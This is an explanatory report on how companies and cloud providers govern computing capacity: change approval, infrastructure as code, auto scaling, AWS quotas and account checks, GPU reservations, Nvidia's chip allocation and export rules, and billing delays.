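Routine provisioning fits the definition of a standard change well. *ITSM for high-velocity teams*, a guide from Atlassian, which sells software for handling such requests, lists adding memory or storage and creating a new database instance among its examples. In ServiceNow's *Change types*, the March 2026 documentation for a competing product, standard changes need neither a colleague's approval nor the board's. Similarly, under Metropolitan State University in Minnesota's *Change Enablement* policy, standard changes need no new assessment each time, and even for riskier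 changes the board may only advise, while a designated person or group decides.

However, "low risk" describes a single change, and a standing permission can cover thousands. One extra test server is unlikely to do any harm, but ten thousand could cost a company a great deal of money. A company that makes server launches a standard change therefore also needs to limit their number and size, which isn't necessary for password resets.

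### Infrastructure as code

With infrastructure as code, engineers describe the servers they want in a text file, and a tool creates them. Terraform, from the software company HashiCorp, is one widely used tool, and AWS offers its own, called CloudFormation. A Terraform file for three small servers can contain this:

```
resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  count         = 3
  ami           = "ami-31814f58"
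  instance_type = "t2.micro"
}
```

Before creating anything, the engineer runs a Terraform plan. Terraform compares the file with its record of what it has built and with what currently exists. If three servers are running and the engineer has changed the count to five, the plan is to add two. If the engineer has deleted the block that defines the servers, the plan is to destroy all three. By default, Terraform then waits for the engineer to type "yes" before it sends the API calls.

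CloudFormation's version of the plan is a change set. AWS's *Change enablement in the cloud*, a guide for companies adapting ITIL procedures, recommends using change sets to check whether a change would delete or replace anything critical. A purchasing committee could never see the effects of an order this exactly before approving it.

Teams normally keep these files in version control, a system that stores every version of a file and records who changed it. An engineer proposes an edit, and a colleague reads the changed lines and approves or rejects them. A pipeline, a series of automated steps, can then test the change and apply it. The colleague's review of the text then replaces any review of the servers. If the edit changes "count = 3" to "count = 5", the colleague approves that line, and nobody needs to look at the two new machines when they start.

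Reviewing a single edit is close to the old approval of an order, except that a fellow engineer does it. That engineer can judge technical fit and has a good idea of whether the project needs the servers, but usually doesn't control the budget. The file also contains no prices, so a switch to a far more expensive server can look like a trivial edit.

The colleague who reviews the file approves a version of it, not each use. A team that builds a fresh copy of its system for every test might apply the same approved file forty times a day. One review therefore serves as standing permission to create every server the file describes, each time the team applies it.

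Before Terraform applies a change, it pauses a last time for someone to type "yes". Pipelines often use an option that skips this step because nobody is at the keyboard. If the company also lets authors approve their own edits, an engineer, a script or an AI agent can change running servers without anyone else seeing the change.

AWS recommends that companies certify the pipeline instead of examining each change. A certified pipeline can deploy changes whenever the team likes, because it blocks any change that has skipped a required test. People approve the tests once, and software applies them. AWS admits that a change can pass the tests and still do harm, so it also wants companies to have a way to reverse it. With those protections, AWS suggests, companies can treat as standard some changes that they would once have assessed individually. AWS earns more when customers provision more, so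 it has an interest in this advice, but its conditions are sensible.

### Auto scaling

With infrastructure as code, somebody usually still edits a file. Auto scaling software requests servers whenever the measured load requires them, so nobody has to edit or send anything.

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running applications across many servers, has a simple rule for this. It runs several identical copies of an application and shares the work among them. An engineer sets a target for how busy each copy should be, for example 60 percent of the processor time reserved for it. Kubernetes regularly measures the average load, by default every 15 seconds, and calculates:

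desired copies = current copies × measured load ÷ target load, rounded up

Suppose four copies are running at 90 percent load and the target is 60 percent. The rule gives 4 × 90 ÷ 60 = 6, so Kubernetes adds two copies. With the same work spread over six copies, the average load falls to 60 percent. If the load later drops to 30 percent, the rule gives 3, and Kubernetes removes three copies after a delay, so that it doesn't react to every brief lull. It also ignores small deviations from the target.

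Several copies of an application can share one server. Suppose each server has room for two copies, so the original four fill two servers. When the load rises, Kubernetes creates a fifth and sixth copy, but they have to wait because neither server has room. A second program, called a cluster autoscaler, detects the waiting copies and requests another server from the cloud provider. On AWS, it usually does this by raising the size of an Auto Scaling group, a set of identical instances that AWS starts and stops to match a requested number. AWS launches the third server, and the two copies start on it. No one has to approve the new copies or the new server.

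An engineer decides some things beforehand, including the target and the minimum and maximum number of copies. The Auto Scaling group has its own minimum and maximum number of servers. If the engineer allows 10 copies but only 4 servers, and those servers have room for only 8 copies, the other two wait.

The maximum matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose a programming error keeps every copy at 100 percent load however many there are. Starting from 4 copies with a target of 60 percent, the rule gives 7, then 12, then 20, then 34. It responds the same way to a software fault, an attack or a crowd of paying customers. With a maximum of 10 copies, growth stops at the second step. Five servers at 10 cents an hour, the original EC2 price, cost $360 over 30 days, and whoever set the maximum effectively agreed to that bill in advance. Raising the maximum to 1,000 would make the possible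 bill a hundred times larger.

Auto scaling also forced companies to reconsider what counts as a change. Under ITIL's definition, every server that an Auto Scaling group adds is a change and needs a record. AWS advises companies to drop this requirement for anything that software deploys without a person triggering it, and to control changes to the group and the machine image it uses instead. This is reasonable, since a mistake in the image will appear on every server that boots from it, and a reviewer who has checked one of those servers learns nothing new from checking the rest.

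Not every growing business needs auto scaling. Even when Animoto's demand was doubling every 12 hours, servers running at 60 percent would have taken almost nine hours to fill up, which was long enough for a manager to approve the next batch if one was on duty. Human approval becomes impractical when load rises within minutes, or when it rises and falls every day and somebody would have to approve the same servers each morning.

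### Does outside approval prevent failures?

The best-known evidence against approval boards comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group now part of Google Cloud. In DevOps, the people who write software also help to run it. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people, most of them engineers or managers in the technology industry.

Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements in DORA's *Survey Questions*, including "Production changes must be approved by an external body" (such as a board or a manager) and a statement that a senior manager had to approve all significant changes. They also reported how often their organisation released software, how long a change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what percentage of changes caused trouble. DORA used these four measures to sort respondents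 into four groups, from "elite" to "low", with about 12 percent in the low group.

People whose organisations had formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. If half the respondents had such a process, about 17 percent of that half would be low performers, against 7 percent of the others, so most organisations with approval boards would still not be low performers. DORA also checked whether formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, which is the purpose of the boards, and found no evidence that it was. Elsewhere, the report describes earlier research as showing that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that it went with fewer failures. This is probably a mistake, because the next paragraph describes the new result as consistent with the earlier research.

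The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four measures concern speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so organisations with boards will tend to score worse even if the boards work well. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because companies often add approvals after a run of failures, as DORA observes. Size could also be a factor. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse in the survey, and DORA attributed this partly to their heavy procedures, but large organisations also tend to have older and more tangled systems.

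The finding of no benefit has a different problem, which is that the survey could detect only very large benefits. Respondents chose their failure rate from six broad bands, the lowest of which was 0 to 15 percent. If a board cut failures from 10 percent of changes to 2 percent, the respondent would tick the same box before and after.

DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media, and contacts of its own and its sponsors, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledged that the sample was probably limited to organisations already familiar with DevOps, whose supporters tend to dislike approval boards. The report gives a margin of error of 3 percent, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample. The researchers also had interests of their own, since Google sells cloud services and Jez Humble, one of the report's four authors, had co-written a well-known book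 in favour of continuous delivery.

Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had better data on failures because it analysed firms' records of more than a million changes made in 2019. The FCA reported in *Implementing technology change* that 1.6 percent of all changes led to an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of the nearly 68,000 "major" ones. The boards that reviewed major changes approved over 90 percent of them, and some rejected no changes all year. The FCA questioned whether the boards provided much assurance.

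The approval rate alone doesn't show that the boards were careless. When about 96 percent of major changes cause no incident, even a board that could foresee every failure should approve most of them. Staff may also drop weak proposals because they expect difficult questions. The extra failures among major changes don't count against the boards either, since major changes are riskier to begin with. It looks worse for the boards that emergency changes, which firms push through with less scrutiny, led to new incidents only 1.5 percent of the time. But as the FCA pointed out, staff may not open a new incident when the change is itself a response to one.

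The number of changes is a simpler reason to doubt that boards examine everything carefully. The average firm in the sample made 35,000 changes in the year, or about 140 every working day. At five minutes each, a board would need more than 11 hours a day to consider them all. Most changes must therefore go through some other route or receive very little attention.

The FCA found that firms with smaller, more frequent releases had higher success rates. DORA similarly reported that extra approvals slow releases down, which makes each release larger and riskier. The FCA was more favourable to governance as a whole than DORA was to boards, finding that firms whose arrangements had been in place for over a year had proportionally fewer incidents. But governance covers much more than boards, and these firms may have been more stable in other ways. The FCA also warned that review by colleagues,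 which DORA recommends in place of boards, is prone to human error.

DORA's recommendation has nonetheless become widely accepted. AWS cites ITIL's own newer guidance to support the view that review within a team can manage risk as well as a board does. DORA's current advice, *Streamlining change approval*, still rests on the 2019 result. Statements about outside approval remain in DORA's *Survey Questions* for its core model, which combines findings from several years. The 2024 edition of *Survey Questions* asked how long approval takes, which is easier to answer than whether it works. DORA (2024) associated a 25 percent increase in AI use with 1.3 percent faster approval, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the approvals.

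All of this research concerns changes to software and live systems in general. The closest it came to provisioning was a statement in the 2019 survey about whether respondents could obtain cloud resources "without raising tickets or requiring human interaction". This kind of self-service is one of the five characteristics in NIST's definition of cloud computing, and the highest-performing teams were 24 times more likely than low performers to have all five. DORA combined the five in that figure, so we can't tell from it how much of the difference came from dropping tickets.

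### Waste and purchases outside the IT department

Many of the old approvals existed to control costs, and companies do waste money on the cloud. In the 2025 edition of an annual survey by Flexera, which sells software for managing cloud costs, cloud users estimated that 27 percent of their spending on cloud infrastructure was wasted. Flexera benefits from a high figure, and this one is only an estimate, but the respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own waste. Even if the true figure were ten points lower, the waste would still be large.

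This doesn't mean managers should approve each server again. Managers approved servers in the 2000s, yet most of the capacity still sat unused, partly to allow for peaks in demand, according to estimates cited by Armbrust and colleagues. Approval also comes too early to stop a common kind of waste, the server that somebody needs in March and forgets in April. A manager would have been right to approve the request in March, but at 10 cents an hour, a server left running costs $876 a year. A monthly list of idle machines would catch more of these servers, and budget alerts might too.

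Reviewing the file does help with servers that are too large from the start. DORA suggests an automated check that blocks any change expected to raise computing or storage costs above a set threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. The budget holder sets the threshold and does not have to read the code.

None of these checks covers a purchase the company doesn't know about. An employee with a corporate card can open a separate cloud account, and the policies that restrict the company's other accounts will not apply to it. The first person to notice may be whoever checks the card statement. Eli Lilly's scientists also paid by card, but the IT group had approved this and provided templates. Without such an arrangement, company data can end up on servers that nobody in IT maintains, and the company can lose access to it when the employee leaves.

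Strict approval probably encourages employees to buy servers by card without permission. A small server at 10 cents an hour costs $72 a month, little enough for many employees to put on expenses rather than wait three weeks for a committee. A company that wants employees to follow its rules has to make the official route almost as quick.

### When a second person is worth the wait

Supporters of manual approval have good arguments besides cost. A reviewer may notice that a new server will expose customer records to the internet, or that another team is moving the same database that night. Software can check for exposed records if somebody has written the rule, but it will miss dangers that nobody thought of. Approval also makes a named person responsible, which matters after an accident.

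The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to record, test, assess and approve every change to their IT systems, according to Liquibase's *What is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*. Liquibase sells software for managing database changes, so it gains from a strict reading of the law. Card-payment standards and US federal guidance often require "segregation of duties", meaning that somebody other than the author must approve a change. The research group DORA, which shares the law's acronym, argues that a colleague's recorded review of the code satisfies this requirement, so a company does not need a board to approve changes.

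The case against manual approval is that it is slow and that approvers stop paying attention. AWS says of the older procedure that, in the worst case, the business runs short of capacity while its own paperwork is under way. A person who approves 140 requests a day will also soon approve them by habit, so the company still waits for each signature but gets little of the scrutiny that was supposed to justify the wait.

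A manager's attention is therefore best spent on the few decisions that set limits for many later ones, such as a new machine image, a higher maximum for a scaling group or the first use of a very expensive type of server. AWS designed its approval tool, Change Manager, on a similar principle. It sends requests to human approvers, but AWS does not intend it for changes that an automated release process makes, unless a change is an exception or needs approval.

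## What does a cloud provider check before it grants more computing capacity?

A company can let its engineers or its software launch servers freely up to the limits its provider has set for the account. These limits start low for a new customer. To run hundreds of servers, the customer has to show that it can pay and get the provider to raise them. For the most sought-after AI chips, it may also have to negotiate a contract. The provider's software makes most of the early decisions and a growing share of the later ones, while its employees handle doubtful accounts, many of the larger limit increases and the biggest deals.

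### Opening an account

To open an AWS account, a customer enters an email address, a password and contact details, marks the account as personal or business, accepts the customer agreement, and adds a payment method and billing address. The last check is by telephone. According to AWS's guide to its European Sovereign Cloud, the customer enters a phone number, copies the characters from a CAPTCHA (a distorted image meant to be hard for programs to read), waits for an automated system to make contact, and enters the PIN it supplies. According to AWS's general instructions, activation can take up to 24 hours but typically takes minutes, so an employee probably never sees an ordinary application.

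AWS calls the telephone step "identity verification", but the PIN shows only that the customer can answer that phone. The email address proves even less, because the address used for the account's most powerful login need not belong to any particular person. AWS sensibly advises companies to register a shared address, such as it.admins@example.com, so that they can still get into the account after an employee leaves.

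The payment card is more useful because a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity, and AWS can rely on that check. AWS may also place a temporary hold of up to a dollar on the card to confirm that it works. A stolen card can pass this test until its owner or the bank notices the theft. AWS normally bills monthly for servers the customer has already used, so a thief could run them for weeks before the first payment fails, and AWS would probably bear the loss.

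None of these steps requires the customer to explain what the servers are for. The choice between a personal and a business account comes closest. The customer agreement forbids some uses, but a customer can accept it with one click, whatever they intend to do.

### When employees examine an account

Online sellers commonly score new customers for fraud risk, using signs such as a billing address in one country and an internet connection in another. AWS very likely does something similar, but it doesn't publish its criteria, which is reasonable because fraudsters would study them. Customers mostly learn that AWS finds their account suspicious when it asks them for documents.

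Some customers then complain on re:Post, AWS's public question-and-answer site. Subair wrote in *Suspended AWS account verification request email went to spam folder* that AWS had suspended the account for about three days, blocking work for clients, even though Subair had already submitted documents. An AWS employee asked colleagues about the case and replied that the "Account Verification team" had just responded to it.

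In *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, another customer, who lived outside the United States but owned a company registered there, complained that AWS kept refusing their documents without explaining what was wrong. The customer had sent the company's founding document, a letter from the US tax authority, a bank statement, a tax form for foreigners and a cover letter describing the business. Ordinary support staff may not know the reason for a refusal either, because an employee told a frustrated customer in *AWS support team specifically related to account verification* that the verification team follows a workflow other staff can't see.

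Customers whose accounts open smoothly have no reason to post, so these complaints can't reveal how often AWS asks for documents or wrongly turns someone away. They do show that a team handles difficult cases, but it is less clear how much its members decide for themselves, because a "workflow" could be mostly software.

The documents mostly establish that a company exists and has a bank account. Only the description of the business relates much to how the customer will use the capacity, and a dishonest customer could make one up. At this stage AWS is probably most concerned about fraud and unpaid bills, and a company with genuine papers and a working card can pass the check whatever it plans to run.

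### Do other providers check more?

Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also ask new customers for a payment card, and both restrict free trials. Google gives trial customers $300 of credit but doesn't let them use GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the calculation for AI) or request higher quotas. Microsoft gives $200 and refuses quota increases until the customer switches to a paid account. Since July 2025, AWS has offered new customers up to $200 of credit on a free plan that ends after six months or when the credit runs out.

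These restrictions make it less worthwhile to open dozens of accounts for the free credit. They also protect beginners, who might otherwise leave a large server running and get a bill they can't pay.

Smaller GPU rental firms such as Runpod and Vast.ai mainly sell prepaid credit. A customer registers, buys credit and rents a GPU, and the firm stops the server when the credit runs out. The customer can't run up much of a debt, so the firm has less reason to investigate who they are. It can still lose money if a customer pays with a stolen card and the card's owner reclaims the payment.

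The strictness of sign-up checks depends much more on when the customer pays than on what the machine can do. A provider that charges in advance may rent a powerful GPU to a new customer after asking fewer questions than AWS would ask someone who wants a small web server.

### How do quotas work?

A customer who passes these checks still can't rent unlimited capacity. AWS capped ordinary accounts at 20 servers in 2006, but today's servers vary so much in size that counting them would be a poor measure of capacity. AWS now sets most EC2 quotas in virtual processors, or vCPUs, each a share of a physical processor. It sets a separate quota for each region and for each broad group of server types.

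AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase* works through an example with the g4dn.xlarge, a server with one GPU and four vCPUs. The account has a quota of 8 for the group that includes this type. AWS will launch a server only if

vCPUs already running + vCPUs requested ≤ quota

Two of these servers use 2 × 4 = 8 vCPUs, so they just fit. A third would bring the total to 12, so AWS refuses to launch it until the customer has a quota of at least 12. If the customer then adds a vt1.3xlarge, a 12-vCPU video-processing server in the same group, the quota has to rise to 24.

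Ordinary servers without GPUs share a larger group. AWS gives the example of a customer who is using a full quota of 64 vCPUs and wants two more servers with 8 each and two with 48 each. The new servers need 16 + 96 = 112 vCPUs, which brings the total to 176. AWS tells this customer to request at least 178, probably because of an arithmetic error. It also recommends asking for 10 to 30 percent more than the expected need, which would be 194 to 229 here.

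Each region has its own quota, so a higher quota in Virginia doesn't help a customer who wants servers in Frankfurt. An account with a quota of 8 in each of ten regions could run only two of the small GPU servers at once in any one region, but 20 across all ten. Anyone relying on quotas to limit the damage from a stolen key has to add up the quotas in every region the account can use.

AWS sets a default value for each quota but warns that an account may start below it if the account is new or rarely used. The starting quota for GPU servers is sometimes zero, so a customer's first attempt to launch one fails even if the payment card is valid and the region has plenty of free machines.

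A quota can protect AWS against fraud and bad debt, protect the customer against accidental spending, and ration scarce machines. AWS doesn't state how much each reason counts. A shortage of GPUs affects old and new customers alike, so lower limits for new accounts probably have more to do with fraud and debt. Low limits on long-standing accounts with little activity also make sense as protection against thieves and mistakes. If an account normally runs one web server, a sudden request for fifty GPU servers is more likely to come from someone who has stolen the account's key.

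A quota is a rather crude limit on spending. In another of AWS's examples, a customer has enough quota to run two p4d.24xlarge servers, which use 96 vCPUs each. AWS points out that the customer can replace them with a single p6-b200.48xlarge, which uses 192. The two p4d servers have sixteen Nvidia A100 chips in total, a model from 2020, while the p6 has eight of the much newer and faster B200. Both options use the same quota, but their hourly prices and the amount of AI training they can do are very different.

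### How does AWS decide on an increase?

To raise a quota, an AWS customer selects it in the console and enters the desired number. AWS grants many small increases automatically and passes larger ones to its support staff, who may approve, refuse or partly grant them. AWS warns that an increase can take a couple of days, so a customer who needs 500 servers that afternoon may have to wait for a person to approve the request.

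Some requests include a description of the intended use. AWS advises customers who want to test several types of GPU server to list the types in this description and say whether they will run them together or one at a time, because this speeds up the process. In its example, a customer wants to test five servers with 16 vCPUs each and two with 96 each. Running them all together takes 80 + 192 = 272 vCPUs. Testing one type at a time takes at most 192, so a reviewer could offer that instead.

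SLAC's computing staff asked similar questions about technical fit before they bought a machine. The cloud provider's support engineer is at a disadvantage because they work for the seller and can't walk down the corridor to see the project. They can compare the request with the account's past use and payments, and perhaps with the number of free machines in the region, but they can't easily check whether a customer who claims to be training a model to read X-rays is doing so.

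The description also doesn't bind the customer. Once AWS has raised the quota, the customer can switch between server types in the same group without a new request, and can use the servers for a different project. AWS presents this flexibility as an advantage, and for honest customers it is one. The support engineer has in effect granted standing permission to run a certain number of vCPUs. The stated use may have helped the customer get that permission, but the software checks later launches only against the number.

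A program can also request an increase. The request-service-quota-increase command in AWS's command-line tool takes the name of the service, the quota and the new value. It has no field for a reason, although support staff can ask for one later if they handle the request. A company could write software that detects when its quota is running out and requests more. If the request is large, an AWS support engineer may be the first person at either company to consider it.

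### Automating the increases

AWS is reducing the number of requests its staff read. In February 2025 it moved quota increases for its DynamoDB database service from manual review to automatic approval. These quotas mostly limit how much data a customer's databases can read and write per second, so a mistake is less alarming than it would be with a large number of GPU servers, but it can still be expensive.

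On 25 November 2025, AWS (2025) announced that its quota service could now adjust quotas "automatically and safely" as a customer's usage grew. Until then, the service's automatic management feature had only warned customers that they were close to a limit. AWS offers the new feature free in all its commercial regions.

AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions* describes a more modest feature than the announcement does. A customer turns on a mode called "Notify and Auto-Adjust" and sets a threshold. If the quota is 100 and the threshold is 80, AWS's software requests an increase for the customer when usage passes 80, without opening a support case. Other software approves or refuses the request. If it refuses, the customer gets a notice with the result "NOT_APPROVED" and no explanation. The customer can then make a manual request, which AWS's support engineers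 can review.

Not every quota qualifies, and customers have to check in the console which of theirs do. Once a customer turns the feature on, a qualifying quota can rise with demand, even months later, without anyone making another decision. For example, when more people visit a website, auto scaling software adds capacity, usage passes the threshold, and AWS's software requests and grants the increase.

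AWS states that it checks automatic requests against "predefined criteria", which "may be more restrictive" than manual review because support engineers can consider extra context. It doesn't publish the criteria. If they are stricter, most increases that the software grants would probably have passed human review too, and automation mainly shortens the wait. Software also can't be persuaded by a false explanation, as an engineer might be. But an experienced engineer might notice something strange about a request that meets every written criterion, such as a small accountancy firm suddenly wanting a large cluster in a region where it has never worked.

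Automatic increases also weaken a safeguard against programming errors that make a system add capacity without end. A fixed quota will eventually stop such a system, but with auto-adjustment the quota might rise as the error continues, unless the criteria detect the problem. Warnings may arrive too late to help. AWS typically sends the first within an hour of usage reaching the threshold, while Kubernetes by default recalculates its needs 240 times an hour. AWS then repeats the warning every 24 hours, or every six hours once usage reaches 95 percent. A company that turns on auto-adjustment should set firm maximums in its own scaling software, because AWS's limit may rise.

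### Reserving GPUs without a salesperson

A quota allows a customer to rent a machine but doesn't guarantee that one will be available. This rarely matters for small servers. For the newest GPUs, demand often exceeds supply, so a customer with ample quota may still be unable to launch a server.

AWS lets customers reserve capacity through an API call. The customer chooses a server type and location, and AWS sets the machines aside and charges the usual hourly rate whether or not the customer uses them. This works when machines are available immediately. Clusters of GPUs often aren't, so AWS introduced Capacity Blocks for them in October 2023. A customer states how many servers it needs and for how long, AWS's software offers dates and a price, and the customer accepts. At launch, a block could contain up to 64 servers with eight H100 chips each, for up to 14 days, and customers could book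 up to eight weeks ahead. AWS later extended the maximum length to about six months.

The largest block on offer at launch was 64 instances with 8 chips each for 14 days, or 172,032 chip-hours. At a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour, it would cost about $688,000. A customer could buy it in a browser or through a program, without discussing terms with an AWS salesperson.

AWS can sell such large blocks through software, without an employee deciding which customer gets the chips, because the terms deal with the usual risks. The customer pays the full price up front, and AWS releases the reservation if the payment doesn't arrive, so AWS isn't left with an unpaid bill. AWS changes the prices according to supply and demand, which discourages customers from booking chips they don't need. Each block also has an end date, after which AWS can give the machines to someone else.

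A customer can shut down an ordinary server after an hour, but it can't cancel a Capacity Block for a refund, so someone who enters 64 instances when they meant 6 will pay for all 64. An administrator can reduce this risk by denying most users permission to buy Capacity Blocks. AWS will not ask what the cluster is for, even though 64 instances contain 512 H100s, enough to train a substantial AI model in two weeks.

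### Contracts and credit checks

AI companies that need tens of thousands of chips for years usually negotiate with the cloud provider. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years. Executives and lawyers discuss deals like this for weeks or months, much as companies once negotiated for entire data centres.

The same is true of the larger neoclouds, which are firms that buy AI chips and rent them out. CoreWeave, one of the biggest, reported that 96 percent of its 2024 revenue came from contracts in which customers committed in advance. A neocloud that buys chips for one customer takes a large risk if that customer can leave at any time. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips had fallen by about 7 percent in a month,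 to $7.19. A firm with 1,000 of these chips and no fixed contracts would take in roughly $390,000 less in a 30-day month than at the old price. A long contract moves that risk to the customer, as long as the customer stays in business and can pay.

Lenders care who the customer is. SemiAnalysis' *How to price a GPU loan* explains that to build a new cluster, a neocloud needs money, a data centre and "offtake", meaning a customer's commitment to rent the capacity. Lenders won't lend without an offtake contract or a guarantee from a large cloud company with a strong credit rating. To win the offtake contract, the neocloud has to show it has enough capital of its own to pay deposits on equipment, but investors won't provide that capital until they see a customer and lenders. Data-centre owners also want evidence of a customer and financing before they rent out space. SemiAnalysis adds that many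 firms get past these circular demands and build their clusters.

Each of these parties has a reason to study the final customer's finances and ask how it will earn enough to pay. That question concerns only the customer's commercial purpose, so a lender would probably worry more about a harmless start-up with no revenue than about a rich company with an alarming research programme.

Negotiating a contract also doesn't bring back human approval for each server. People review the contract carefully before signing it, and it then gives the customer standing permission to use a very large amount of capacity. The customer's engineers and software typically start and stop machines through an API, as they would with a small account.

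### How Nvidia decides who gets chips

Neoclouds need approval from their own supplier too. Nvidia makes most of the chips they rent out, and it can't always fill every order at once. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company works out a forecast with each customer because both chips and data centres take a long time to build. The customer then has to place a purchase order. Without one, Huang said, "all the talking in the world won't make a difference". Nvidia fills orders on a "first in, first out" basis, but if a buyer's data centre isn't ready, it may serve another customer first.

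Huang rejected Patel's suggestion that Nvidia deliberately spreads its chips among neoclouds to keep them in business. He also said Nvidia never sells to the highest bidder, because he wants customers to be able to rely on a quoted price. AWS does the opposite with Capacity Blocks. A seller that doesn't raise its price when chips run short has to choose among willing buyers in some other way. Software could run a queue, but deciding whose forecast is believable and whose data centre is ready takes more judgement, so Nvidia's pricing policy is one reason that people are still involved.

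Faisal, citing The Information, reported on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips, and that Nvidia can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Faisal doesn't name the original article, but it was probably The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia*, a newsletter that begins with Huang's close watch over how Nvidia divides chips among cloud companies. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the terms, so the claim depends on The Information's reporting. Nvidia seems to have been interested in these names before, judging by the headline of an earlier article in The Information, *In an Unusual Move, Nvidia Wants to Know Its Customers’ Customers*.

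Faisal attributes Nvidia's new demand for customer lists mainly to US export controls, which tightened that month to cover Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. But the lists would also help Nvidia estimate how many chips customers need. If an AI company needs 10,000 chips and asks three neoclouds for offers, each neocloud might include the 10,000 in its own forecast, and Nvidia would see demand for 30,000. If all three had to name their customers, Nvidia could spot the duplicates. The Information's newsletter mentions growing questions about a possible glut of AI chips the following year, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to look for double counting. The reported request for each customer's capacity needs also fits this explanation well, since a company worried only about export rules would mostly need names and locations.

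Other reported conditions concern China. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, citing the Financial Times, describes a rule that Nvidia's sales staff passed on verbally in summer 2026. Cloud companies anywhere in the world that wanted new deals had to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue from customers outside China. Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* cites a CNBC report of a slightly different test, under which Nvidia wouldn't sell to firms that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

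The two tests can produce different results. For example, a neocloud with 100 GPUs might rent 55 to Chinese customers at $4 an hour and 45 to others at $6. It would earn $220 an hour from the first group and $270 from the second. It would pass the revenue test because about 55 percent of its revenue comes from outside China, but fail the other test because more than half of its GPUs go to Chinese customers. When a company states such terms only orally, its customers may not know which test applies.

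After the US government's new rule in November, some companies that sell Nvidia's chips told neoclouds that they wouldn't supply any firm that rented even part of its capacity to Chinese customers, according to Singh. Resellers had reason to be stricter than the law required, because breaking export rules could cost them far more than the sale they would lose by refusing a doubtful buyer.

Nvidia also appears to have checked some buyers in person. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* summarises a Financial Times report that the company had cut its approved customers in the region by more than half, under pressure from Washington. Nvidia staff reportedly visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed the people who would use the chips, to make sure buyers were real businesses and not fronts for smuggling. This is far more than AWS asks of someone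 who opens an account. The interviews were mainly meant to find out where the chips would end up, though they may well have covered what the chips were for.

Some neoclouds can also produce a customer list more easily than others. A firm with five large contracts can name its customers years ahead, but one that rents GPUs by the hour to thousands of people with prepaid credit can list only its current accounts. Nvidia's reported terms would therefore favour neoclouds that negotiate with a few big customers over those that sell to anyone with a payment card. Even a complete list would name only the account holders, who could rent their capacity out again to customers Nvidia doesn't know about.

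## What can stop a server once it is running?

Both the customer and the provider can stop a running server at any time. The customer sends an API call, which needs only credentials and permission, as the launch did. The provider owns the physical machine and can shut it down or lock the whole account. But a person or program first has to notice that the server should stop, and noticing can take far longer than starting the server did.

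### How late is the billing data?

EC2 charges for each second a server runs, but customers don't see the charges that quickly. According to AWS, its spending tracker, AWS Budgets, updates up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. In its advice on using the tool, AWS promises only that the underlying billing data will refresh at least once a day. A new server is usually ready within two minutes, so a program can start many servers between updates.

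Other providers have similar delays. Cloudaware, which sells software that collects billing data from several clouds, reports in *Data Health & Freshness* that Microsoft Azure usually updates its billing exports daily and Google Cloud several times a day. Actual costs on Google Cloud typically appear within a day but can take longer, which Google attributes in *Manage spend cap budgets* to the complexity of its billing systems.

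A server's basic cost is its known price multiplied by the time it has run. Firms that rent out GPUs for prepaid credit stop a server when the credit runs out. A large customer's full bill is harder to calculate, because it combines many services with discounts that the provider may apply weeks later, but a provider that wanted to could act on a rough figure long before the final bill.

A budget on AWS is an amount of money and a list of people or programs to notify. By itself, it doesn't stop anything. AWS can also send an alert when it forecasts that the customer will go over budget, which helps if spending is rising gradually over several weeks. It helps much less with a sudden jump, because the forecast depends on the same late spending data.

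### What does an unread alert cost?

The cost of a mistake is roughly:

hourly price × number of servers × hours until somebody stops them

Suppose a company has a monthly budget of $5,000 and has spent almost none of it. At 8 p.m. on a Friday, a programming error starts 20 GPU servers with eight chips each. At a hypothetical $4 per chip-hour, the servers cost $640 an hour in total and use up the budget just before 4 a.m. But AWS updated its billing figures shortly before the error and doesn't update them again for 12 hours, so the alert goes out at 8 a.m. on Saturday, when the company already owes $7,680.

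If an engineer reads the alert at 9 a.m. and stops the servers, the bill is 32 × 20 × 13 = $8,320. If the alert goes to a manager who reads it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the servers will have run for 61 hours and cost $39,040. The late data accounts for $7,680 of that, and the unread email for the other $31,360. Having someone on call at weekends would therefore save this company much more than getting billing data faster.

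Twenty small servers at 10 cents an hour would have cost only $122 by Monday morning, so these delays matter mainly for expensive machines or very large numbers of cheap ones. The company's quota can also limit the loss, because AWS checks it before each launch without needing billing data. With enough quota for only two of the GPU servers, the company would have lost $3,904 by Monday. It would also have stayed within its budget, so the alert for exceeding it would not have gone out.

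### Automatic budget actions

Customers who don't want to depend on somebody reading an email can attach an automatic action to a budget. In an example from AWS, when spending reaches 80 percent of the budget, software applies a policy that denies the customer's users permission to create more resources. This would help against an error that keeps launching servers, but it would have saved nothing in the Friday example, because all 20 servers were already running.

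An action reduces that bill only if it stops running servers. AWS offers an open-source tool, Budget Controls, that can do this. It labels each resource it supports Inform, Stop or Terminate. With the label set to Stop, the tool could have ended the Friday error on Saturday morning, limiting the bill to about $7,680. But the default is Inform, which only reminds the account's owner that the resource is in use. AWS designed the tool for customers with no experience of its services, who are probably the least likely to change the default.

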